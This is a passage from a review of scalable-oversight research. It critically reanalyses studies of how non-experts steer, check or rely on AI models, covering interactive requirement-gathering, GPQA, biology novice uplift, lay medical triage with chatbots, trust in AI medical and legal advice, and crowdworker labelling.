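People can also guide an AI before it produces something they would struggle to check. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a user begins with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. The model divides the project into a tree of topics and asks about each one in turn. The user chooses from a list, ranks the options, or says they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. Finally, it writes a requirements document for the developers.

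To measure success, the researchers needed to know what the user really wanted. They had language models write requirements documents for existing websites, treated each document as a user's true wishes, and divided it into a checklist of requirements. The alignment score is the share of these requirements that the new document satisfies, so a document that meets 20 of 40 scores 0.5.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Tree of simple questions |
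|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The study highlights a 54% improvement, the relative increase from 0.359 to 0.554 for Gemini. The increase was 19% when compared with the Gemini coding tool, which asked no questions. For Claude, the tree beat the coding tool by only 2 percentage points.

The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five sections of each document. With GPT-5, the tree led free conversation by at most 13 points in any section, but its reported overall lead is 17 points. For Gemini, a simple average of the section scores rises from 0.40 to 0.53, a 31% improvement.

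These scores came from simulated non-experts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played the user in all 37 test cases, and another model judged the documents. In a separate check, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer as human annotators 68% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as this person answered more questions, but one person is too few to show how well the method works for others.

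The researchers describe the results as expert-level, but even the best average score left a third of the requirements unmet. They did not test the model with an expert answering its questions, so their results don't show how much of the expertise gap the method closed.

They also tried training a model to ask better questions by penalizing it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the alignment score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.559, but that requires someone to know what the finished document should contain.

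The questions helped users express their wishes more than they helped them check the model's work. In one case, a real user had to plan a university website. The user ranked quick access to information, easy access to internal systems and the university's image as the main goals. The model turned these preferences into a document with a single login for all systems and extra identity checks. This document met the checklist's security requirement but left out the news centre that the target document called for. The user could say that easy access mattered without knowing anything about login systems, but the procedure didn't help them judge whether the model had chosen a good one.

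## Assisted novices on graduate-level science

A non-expert who can't judge an answer can still look things up. To measure how much a model helps, researchers need to know how well non-experts do with only a search engine on questions whose answers are hard to find online.

### Half an hour with a search engine

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts answered only 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes on each question. Specialists who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised a mistake.

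Guessing would score 25%, so the non-experts gained very little from their half hour by scoring 34%. In the know-or-guess formula used for the 2022 chatbot experiment, people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest. k is about 0.12 for the non-experts, counting answers they found as known, and 0.53 for the specialists, who scored 65%.

Searching can help much more than this. The ten people who researched law, surgery and Lojban without AI help scored 73% on two-choice questions, which makes k 0.46. The two groups may have differed in ability, but the difference in questions probably matters more, because GPQA's question writers tried to make searching useless. On questions like theirs, an overseer who doubts a model's answer will rarely be able to find out online whether it is right.

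Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that two independent specialists both answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. This selection removes many questions with doubtful answers, but it also exaggerates the gap between specialists and non-experts. The original specialists have a perfect score on Diamond by construction, but some of their correct answers will have been guesses, so new specialists would probably score lower. Models have improved substantially since the test came out, when GPT-4 scored 39%.

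### Novices with several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how well novices perform when they have several leading models as well as the web. "Dual-use" knowledge has both beneficial and harmful applications, and "in silico" tasks are done entirely on a computer. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or problems.

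The 57 participants described themselves as biology novices. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and communications, worked through questions from six benchmarks over two months. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one longer task from the remaining two benchmarks.

Participants in the control condition could search the internet but could not use language models, and had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results. Those in the assisted condition could also use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could run Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The time limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the benchmarks and four to 13 hours on the others. Participants could stop earlier if they were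 no longer making progress.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post about this study and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, calls both randomised controlled trials. This is only partly right for Zhang and colleagues' study. They randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to one condition, but the other ten people alternated between conditions from task to task. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, which is useful when abilities vary. But the results on six of the eight benchmarks still depend on ten people, and on most of those benchmarks only two people worked on each question.

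### How much the models helped

Assisted novices did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase by a factor of between three and four. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

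These percentages are low partly because the scoring was strict. On three of the benchmarks, each question came with a list of statements, and participants had to select every correct one and no others. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. If each question had five statements and a person judged each one independently, they would need to judge about 77% of statements correctly to score 27.7%, because 0.77 to the fifth power is about 0.27. The control group's 5.1% corresponds to about 55%, only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a person would have to change to reach the correct answer, and assisted novices needed fewer changes than unassisted ones at every checkpoint.

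Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, says the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. On one programming task with a five-hour limit, novices scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. But the 13-hour task was the one benchmark where models did not help. The control group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups a key research paper for this task, so the control group didn't have to find the most important source.

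### Beating the specialists

Four of the benchmarks had scores from specialists, and assisted novices beat them on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with the specialists' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0%. The specialists did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 32.5% compared with the novices' 25.3%.

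The comparison favours the novices in two ways. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while specialists had 15 to 30. Specialists also couldn't use language models or consult their colleagues, though they could use any other resource. The result shows that a novice with more time and several models can outscore a specialist who has neither. It doesn't show how well specialists would do with the same help, which matters when choosing between a novice and a specialist as an overseer.

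### The oversight gain

The models often did better alone than with a novice. The table compares assisted novices with models alone on four benchmarks. The last column is the oversight gain, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' scores.

| Benchmark | Assisted novices | Models alone | Oversight gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 points |
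| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | −18.3 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | −23.9 points |

The first gain assumes that the control group scored no more than 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is likely given the group's low overall scores. In the other rows, the models clearly outperformed unassisted novices.

On the Human Pathogen test, assisted novices scored 31 points higher than the control group, which scored 10.4%, but they only matched the models' average score. Unless all the models scored almost exactly the same, the best one did better than the assisted novices.

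The specialists' scores also show that this was not a true sandwich. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and the specialists 32.5%, so the model was above both groups of people. The formula for the share of the gap closed then gives an absurd result:

(25.3 − 49.2) / (32.5 − 49.2) = −23.9 / −16.7 ≈ 143%

The novices did much worse than the model, yet by the formula they closed more than 100% of the gap. The formula can't be used once a model outperforms the specialists, even if the questions still have reliable answers.

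### The exception

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be at the limits of human knowledge, assisted novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. They call the exam short-answer in most of the paper, but in their list of formats they describe it as multiple choice. If the list is right, the questions were not very open-ended.

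The result may also be luck. The exam had 18 questions with one participant on each, and a score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers. The best model's accuracy would give about four on average. A lead of roughly one question is very weak evidence that novices added anything.

Some participants had also found questions from the exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that exam early. Any answers participants had already found this way would have raised their scores without the models' help.

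Participants may still have a real advantage over the models. They had up to four hours per question and could compare several models, whereas each model was scored working alone. Someone who notices that two models disagree and works out which one is right can do better than either. A larger set of unpublished questions could test this.

### Confidence

Participants entered their best answer so far every 30 minutes, with a confidence rating from 1 to 100. Those with models were more confident than the control group at every checkpoint. Their scores also improved over time on most benchmarks, while the control group's hardly changed.

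Both groups were overconfident. When participants reported complete confidence, assisted novices scored about 45% on average and the control group scored about 35%. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the assisted novices as better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

But better calibration can come with more confident mistakes. Assisted novices' ratings were heavily concentrated between 90 and 100, while the control group's were more spread out. Suppose assisted novices were completely confident in 60 of 100 answers and the control group in 20. At the accuracies above, a laboratory that accepted all of these answers would accept 33 wrong ones from the assisted novices and 13 from the control group, even though the assisted novices were better calibrated.

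### Learning, deferring and catching errors

A novice with a model's help can get a high score by learning enough about the subject to work out the answers, by copying the model, or by noticing and correcting some of its errors. The invented example below shows how all three could lead to the same total. Each person answers 100 questions, and the model gets 60 of them right.

| What the novice does | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | Total | Later score without the model, on new questions |
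|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the model's explanations | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Defers to the model | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 10% |
| Catches some of the model's errors | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% | 10% |

The novice who learns also believes the model's mistakes, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. This novice scores the same as the one who defers until both answer new questions without the model. Researchers can identify the third novice only by scoring the questions the model got right separately from those it got wrong.

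Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures are totals, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They do rule out one simple form of deference, copying the best model on every question, which would have produced far higher scores on LAB-Bench and the molecular biology questions. But novices had several models and no way of knowing which was best. On the Human Pathogen test, picking a model at random and copying all its answers would give an expected score of about 41.1%, almost exactly what the novices scored.

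A language model labelled participants' written notes. By its labels, 80.5% of assisted participants had asked a model directly for an answer, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. These percentages fit a total of 77, but the whole study had only 57 people, so they probably count some people more than once. Zhang and colleagues also found that more deference to the models was associated with higher scores, as one would expect when the models are much better than the people using them.

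The evidence that novices caught the models' errors is weaker. According to the labels, 83.1% tried to verify something a model had told them, but a check may find nothing. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that model access made "major error correction" more common by 37 percentage points, and suggest that these corrections may account for the improvement better than the models' explanations do. However, the label covers any serious flaw a participant fixed, including flaws in their own work. Only 16.9% of the assisted cases contained such a correction, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of 37 points.

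One assisted participant reported "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles", and another said their understanding had progressed only a little, but these are two people's impressions. A better test would be to check the unassisted scores of the ten people without a science background, who kept switching between conditions for two months. If they were learning biology from the models, those scores should have risen over that time.

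### When deference looks like skill

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found clearer signs of deference on a different task. Its 95 participants, some of them experienced tutors, judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. The AI help came from versions of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained for the task, the best of which was 88% accurate. People with AI help did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. Participants who weren't tutors followed the AI's advice more consistently, which raised their accuracy, while experienced tutors often overrode correct advice.

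So the person who catches more of an AI's errors can score lower overall. Suppose the AI is right on 88 of 100 cases. Someone who always follows it scores 88%. Someone who corrects half of its 12 errors but also rejects a quarter of its 88 right answers scores 66 + 6 = 72%. An experimenter who looked only at total accuracy would choose the first person as overseer, although that person would approve every mistake the AI made.

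In one of their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues tested whether people had learned something by asking them about a point that the model didn't discuss. For example, a participant might read a debate about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research, and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit of debate carrying over, but the percentages match an increase from 45 to 52 correct answers among 89 people, which could easily be due to chance.

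Even a large improvement on this test would not prove that people had understood the subject. The debaters had to keep their arguments consistent with a general position on, for example, whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. A participant who simply accepted the winning side's position could apply it to the next question and answer that correctly too.

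## Lay people and medical or legal advice from AI

In most of the experiments so far, participants were given a complete question that someone else had written, often with the possible answers listed. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own stomach pain has to write the question themselves and decide which symptoms to mention. They must then decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe and whether to stay at home or call an ambulance. They can make a mistake at any of these steps, even when the chatbot has the medical knowledge.

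### A trial with ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested all of these steps in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a scenario, imagined being the patient and chose the healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

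Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on this list. The scenarios covered common problems such as gallstones, pneumonia and anaemia. They also included irrelevant information, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

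The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

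| Who answers | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Controls | 40–48% | about 43% |

The first range for the controls combines two sources. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools named the condition more than 40% of the time. Bean and colleagues report that the controls' odds of naming it were 1.76 times those of participants with a model, which puts the controls' rate at 48% at most.

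People given access to a model were therefore worse at naming a relevant condition than people who used their usual sources. Access made no detectable difference to how often people chose the right service, where guessing would score 20%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Working alone, the models averaged 94.9% on identifying conditions and 56.3% on choosing a service. Participants using the models scored at least 60 points lower on conditions and at least 12 points lower on services, so the oversight gain was negative for both. Participants came within a few points of the model in the experiments with legal and surgical questions, where they read a finished question with two possible answers.

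The table also shows that Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right service less than half the time. The trial did not have other doctors do the same task, so nobody knows how often a doctor working from the same text would have agreed with the three doctors who wrote the scenarios.

### Where the answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. The models had averaged 95% when given the full scenario, so conversing with participants lowered the rate by about 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so at most half of the participants whose model mentioned a relevant condition can have named one in that answer.

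Participants were also poor at picking out the good suggestions, doing only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants named 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of those were relevant.

The scoring probably exaggerates the second loss. Participants lost no points for wrong conditions, so someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have scored about 69% without judging anything. Participants gave up this advantage if they named only the condition they thought most likely. They were also paid £2.25 to think about an imaginary illness, and someone in real pain might read the replies more carefully.

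Two participants' conversations with GPT-4o show how the first loss can happen. In the scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache from a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Both participants told GPT-4o about the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

One participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache" and didn't say it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room.

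The second participant's message left out a medically important detail, the headache's sudden onset, though Bean and colleagues present the case as a model giving opposite advice in response to very similar messages. According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2026), sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of something very serious. The participant had read that the headache was sudden but probably didn't realise that this mattered. GPT-4o was still told about the stiff neck, and a doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. The participant could hardly have spotted the mistake in the reply, because that takes the same knowledge as knowing to mention the onset.

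Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Two started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. Two others focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

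Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made it harder for the model to help. Others judged its answers by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But participants could sometimes correct a model. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the participant steered it back to the right conclusion. Another participant seems to have deliberately withheld information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible check, although the model has to make its first suggestions without that information.

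### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with the scores of the people who had used it. The models' exam scores were mostly higher, as expected, but they didn't predict which scenarios people would get right. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

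An exam question already contains the facts that a doctor would have collected, and its list of options rules out most other possibilities. In the headache case, an exam question would have included the fact that the pain came on suddenly. Multiple-choice experiments with human overseers share this limitation. They can measure whether someone recognises a good answer, but not whether that person would have given the model enough information to produce one.

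The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o replaced the human participant, instructed to use lay language and to have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants' rates. Their results were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which services real participants would get right, and did not predict which conditions they would name.

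This matters for research on scalable oversight because simulated non-experts are much cheaper than real ones. The experiment on steering a model with simple questions, for example, relied mostly on a simulated user. If simulated users describe their needs more completely than people do, such experiments will make a technique look better than it is.

### Newer systems

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and far stronger models have come out since. Better medical knowledge alone would help little with naming conditions, because the models already named them almost perfectly when given the whole scenario. A newer model might still do better by asking for missing facts, and the choice of service left plenty of room for improvement. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better.

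In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot helps more when it asks more questions. They invited Fitbit app users to describe their real symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions. The basic version let users lead the conversation. The other four gathered more information before reaching a final list of possible diagnoses, either by working through the standard questions doctors learn or by choosing their own.

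The researchers counted a list as correct if one of its top five diagnoses matched what a healthcare provider had told the user. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the basic one. The two versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and the two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests that a model can recover some of the information people leave out without needing a script written by doctors.

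However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users believed or did after reading it. An interview could prevent the loss in the headache conversation and still leave people unable to choose between five possible diagnoses. The accuracy figures also come only from the roughly 9% of users who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and depend on those users reporting it correctly.

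*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports serious errors by a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, even though the test involved no lay users. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex to produce 960 responses. The tool recognised typical emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours.

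In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, though the size of this effect is very uncertain (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), an expanded replication, argues that the format of a triage test also affects how many failures it finds.

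None of these studies scored the decisions laypeople made after consulting a 2026 model. Bean and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of how a consultation can fail, but only weak evidence of how often that happens with current models.

### Judging medical answers by reading them

Judging an answer is difficult even for people who don't have to describe the problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and the rest as low.

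They then ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten questions, each with a single answer from a doctor or from GPT-3. In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written the answers and rated them in several ways:

| Rating by lay readers | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
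| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy answers scored about the same as the doctors'. Readers also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand.

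For oversight, it is more useful to compare high-accuracy AI answers with low-accuracy ones. Of 100 answers from GPT-3, 56 would be high accuracy and 44 low accuracy. At the rates in the table, lay readers would approve about 53 of the high-accuracy answers and 38 of the low-accuracy ones. Low-accuracy answers would then make up 42% of the approved answers, compared with 44% of all 100.

Some "low accuracy" answers may have been acceptable, though, because an answer fell into this group even if three doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The doctors may also have been too harsh. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them well below the doctors' answers, while a separate group of doctors who didn't know saw no significant difference. If some of the low-accuracy answers were acceptable, lay readers were right to approve them, and the study understates how discerning they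 were.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of low-accuracy AI answers. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The third experiment labelled answers as written by a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of who had written them. The labels had little effect overall. Participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label had no such effect on low-accuracy answers.

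GPT-3 is far older than the models in Bean and colleagues' trial. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but laypeople might still miss the ones that remained. Experts and laypeople also often disagreed in a small study of a later model, ChatGPT-4.0. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review article, Zada and colleagues asked the model for diagnoses using incomplete descriptions like those a patient might give. Experts and non-experts agreed about only 34% of its 94 answers. That figure alone doesn't show which group was more lenient.

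### Willingness to act on legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with a total of 288 UK residents. The researchers wrote 18 short requests for help with traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real questions from an online forum. Three lawyers and GPT-4o each answered them. The lawyers were unpaid and didn't see the model's answers.

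In the first experiment, 100 people each read all 18 cases, nine with a lawyer's advice and nine with the model's. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them knew whether a lawyer or the model had written it. The second experiment repeated the task with 78 new people, none of whom knew the source.

| Experiment | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
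|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. Showing the source removed most of the difference, and what remained could be due to chance. The preference was small, at half a point or less on a nine-point scale, and people were fairly willing to act on everything they read. Only three lawyers took part, so the preference may have more to do with how those three wrote than with how lawyers write in general.

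In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a model had written each text. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random text by a lawyer and a random text by the model, a typical participant would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time. This is reliably better than guessing, but it would be little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular piece of advice.

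The first two experiments recorded participants' willingness to act on the advice, and the third recorded their guesses about who had written the text. None measured whether the advice was legally correct, so a preference for the model's advice could mean that participants recognised better advice, or only that they found it clearer or more reassuring.

In one of the planning cases, a homeowner wanted to put up a metal fence, but the council had refused planning permission and insisted on timber. GPT-4o's answer treated the council as entitled to do this and advised the homeowner to comply, look for alternatives and consult a professional. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour. Exceptions apply in places such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right and no exception applies, a homeowner who followed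 the model's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build.

Participants saw only one of the two answers. Those who read GPT-4o's had no sign that its basic assumption might be wrong, because the homeowner had made the same assumption in the question. The advice also sounds prudent, which may make people more willing to follow it.

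## Crowdworkers and experts labelling language

Most of the laypeople described so far judged answers on their own. Researchers who need large amounts of labelled text often pay several crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to label each item, then combine their labels. The combined labels can be as accurate as an expert's even when no single worker's are, but only if the workers make different mistakes.

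### Five tasks on Mechanical Turk

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels and that they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn. Workers had to:

- rate the emotions in news headlines
- rate how similar two words are in meaning
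- decide whether one sentence follows from another
- decide which of two events happened first
- decide which meaning of "president" a passage uses.

Ten workers labelled each item, and all 21,690 labels together cost $25.82.

The headlines allow the clearest comparison because six experts had rated them separately. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average of the other experts' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Across six emotions, a single expert scored 0.58 on average and a single non-expert worker scored 0.42. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the score to 0.59, about the same as a single expert's.

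The number of workers needed to match one expert depended on the emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers (0.69) scored slightly below one expert (0.71). The experts were easier to match on anger because they often disagreed with each other, so a single expert scored only 0.46.

On the sentence task, workers had to recognise, for example, that "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump". The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts had agreed with one another 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the part of the set.

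All five tasks mostly need careful reading, so the results are good evidence that several careful readers can replace one trained reader. They are weak evidence about tasks where the expert knows something the crowd doesn't.

### Why voting works, and when it fails

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

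0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. Voting helps here because when one member is wrong, the other two are often right and outvote them.

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 questions contain a trap. Each person is right 80% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on those with a trap. Individual accuracy is still 70%, since 64 + 6 = 70, but voting helps much less:

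| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, unrelated mistakes | Majority accuracy, 20 questions with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80% |

On the questions with a trap, most people are wrong, so adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A researcher who knew only that individuals scored 70% could not tell which column applied.

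Snow and colleagues also tried giving more accurate workers more weight. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Using natural logarithms, this is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for someone who is right 70% of the time. One 90% worker therefore outvotes two 70% workers, whose combined weight is 1.69.

The version they used also tracked how each worker responded when the right answer was yes and when it was no. This can correct a worker's tendency to say yes too often, even if every other worker shares it. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task. But it needs some expert labels to measure each worker's habits, so researchers can't use it in the inner loop of a sandwiching experiment.

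### A different standard for empathy

Laypeople may also disagree with experts because they apply a different standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four collections with a total of 21 rating questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions and how much unsolicited advice they gave.

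These questions have no verified answers, so Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 items and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The study used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences on the rating scale much more than small ones.

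The median kappa between experts was 0.58. Kappa between the crowd and the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The paper is inconsistent about the crowd-expert figures. Its full table has the same median but a range of 0.12 to 0.70, and its discussion gives the median as 0.20.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. This suggests that crowdworkers share a tendency to rate high, because unrelated mistakes should lower ratings about as often as they raise them. Carelessness could explain some of the difference, since random clicking gives average ratings near the middle of the scale, which would be higher than the experts' ratings wherever those were low.

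The conversations are better evidence that the standards differed. In one, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations from this collection that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

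Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judged what the supporters wrote. If so, adding more crowdworkers would only measure the lay standard more precisely. The same collection had a median of three crowd ratings per conversation, and the crowd's average still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

The researchers also conclude that training crowdworkers doesn't close the gap, but the evidence is mixed. In one collection, crowdworkers had up to an hour of training. Their kappa with the experts was 0.51 on whether a reply explored the person's feelings, well below the 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts. But on whether it expressed warmth or concern, their kappa was 0.70, higher than the 0.35 to 0.56 between pairs of experts. Part of that lead comes from comparing the crowd with the median of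 three expert ratings, which is less noisy than one expert's rating.

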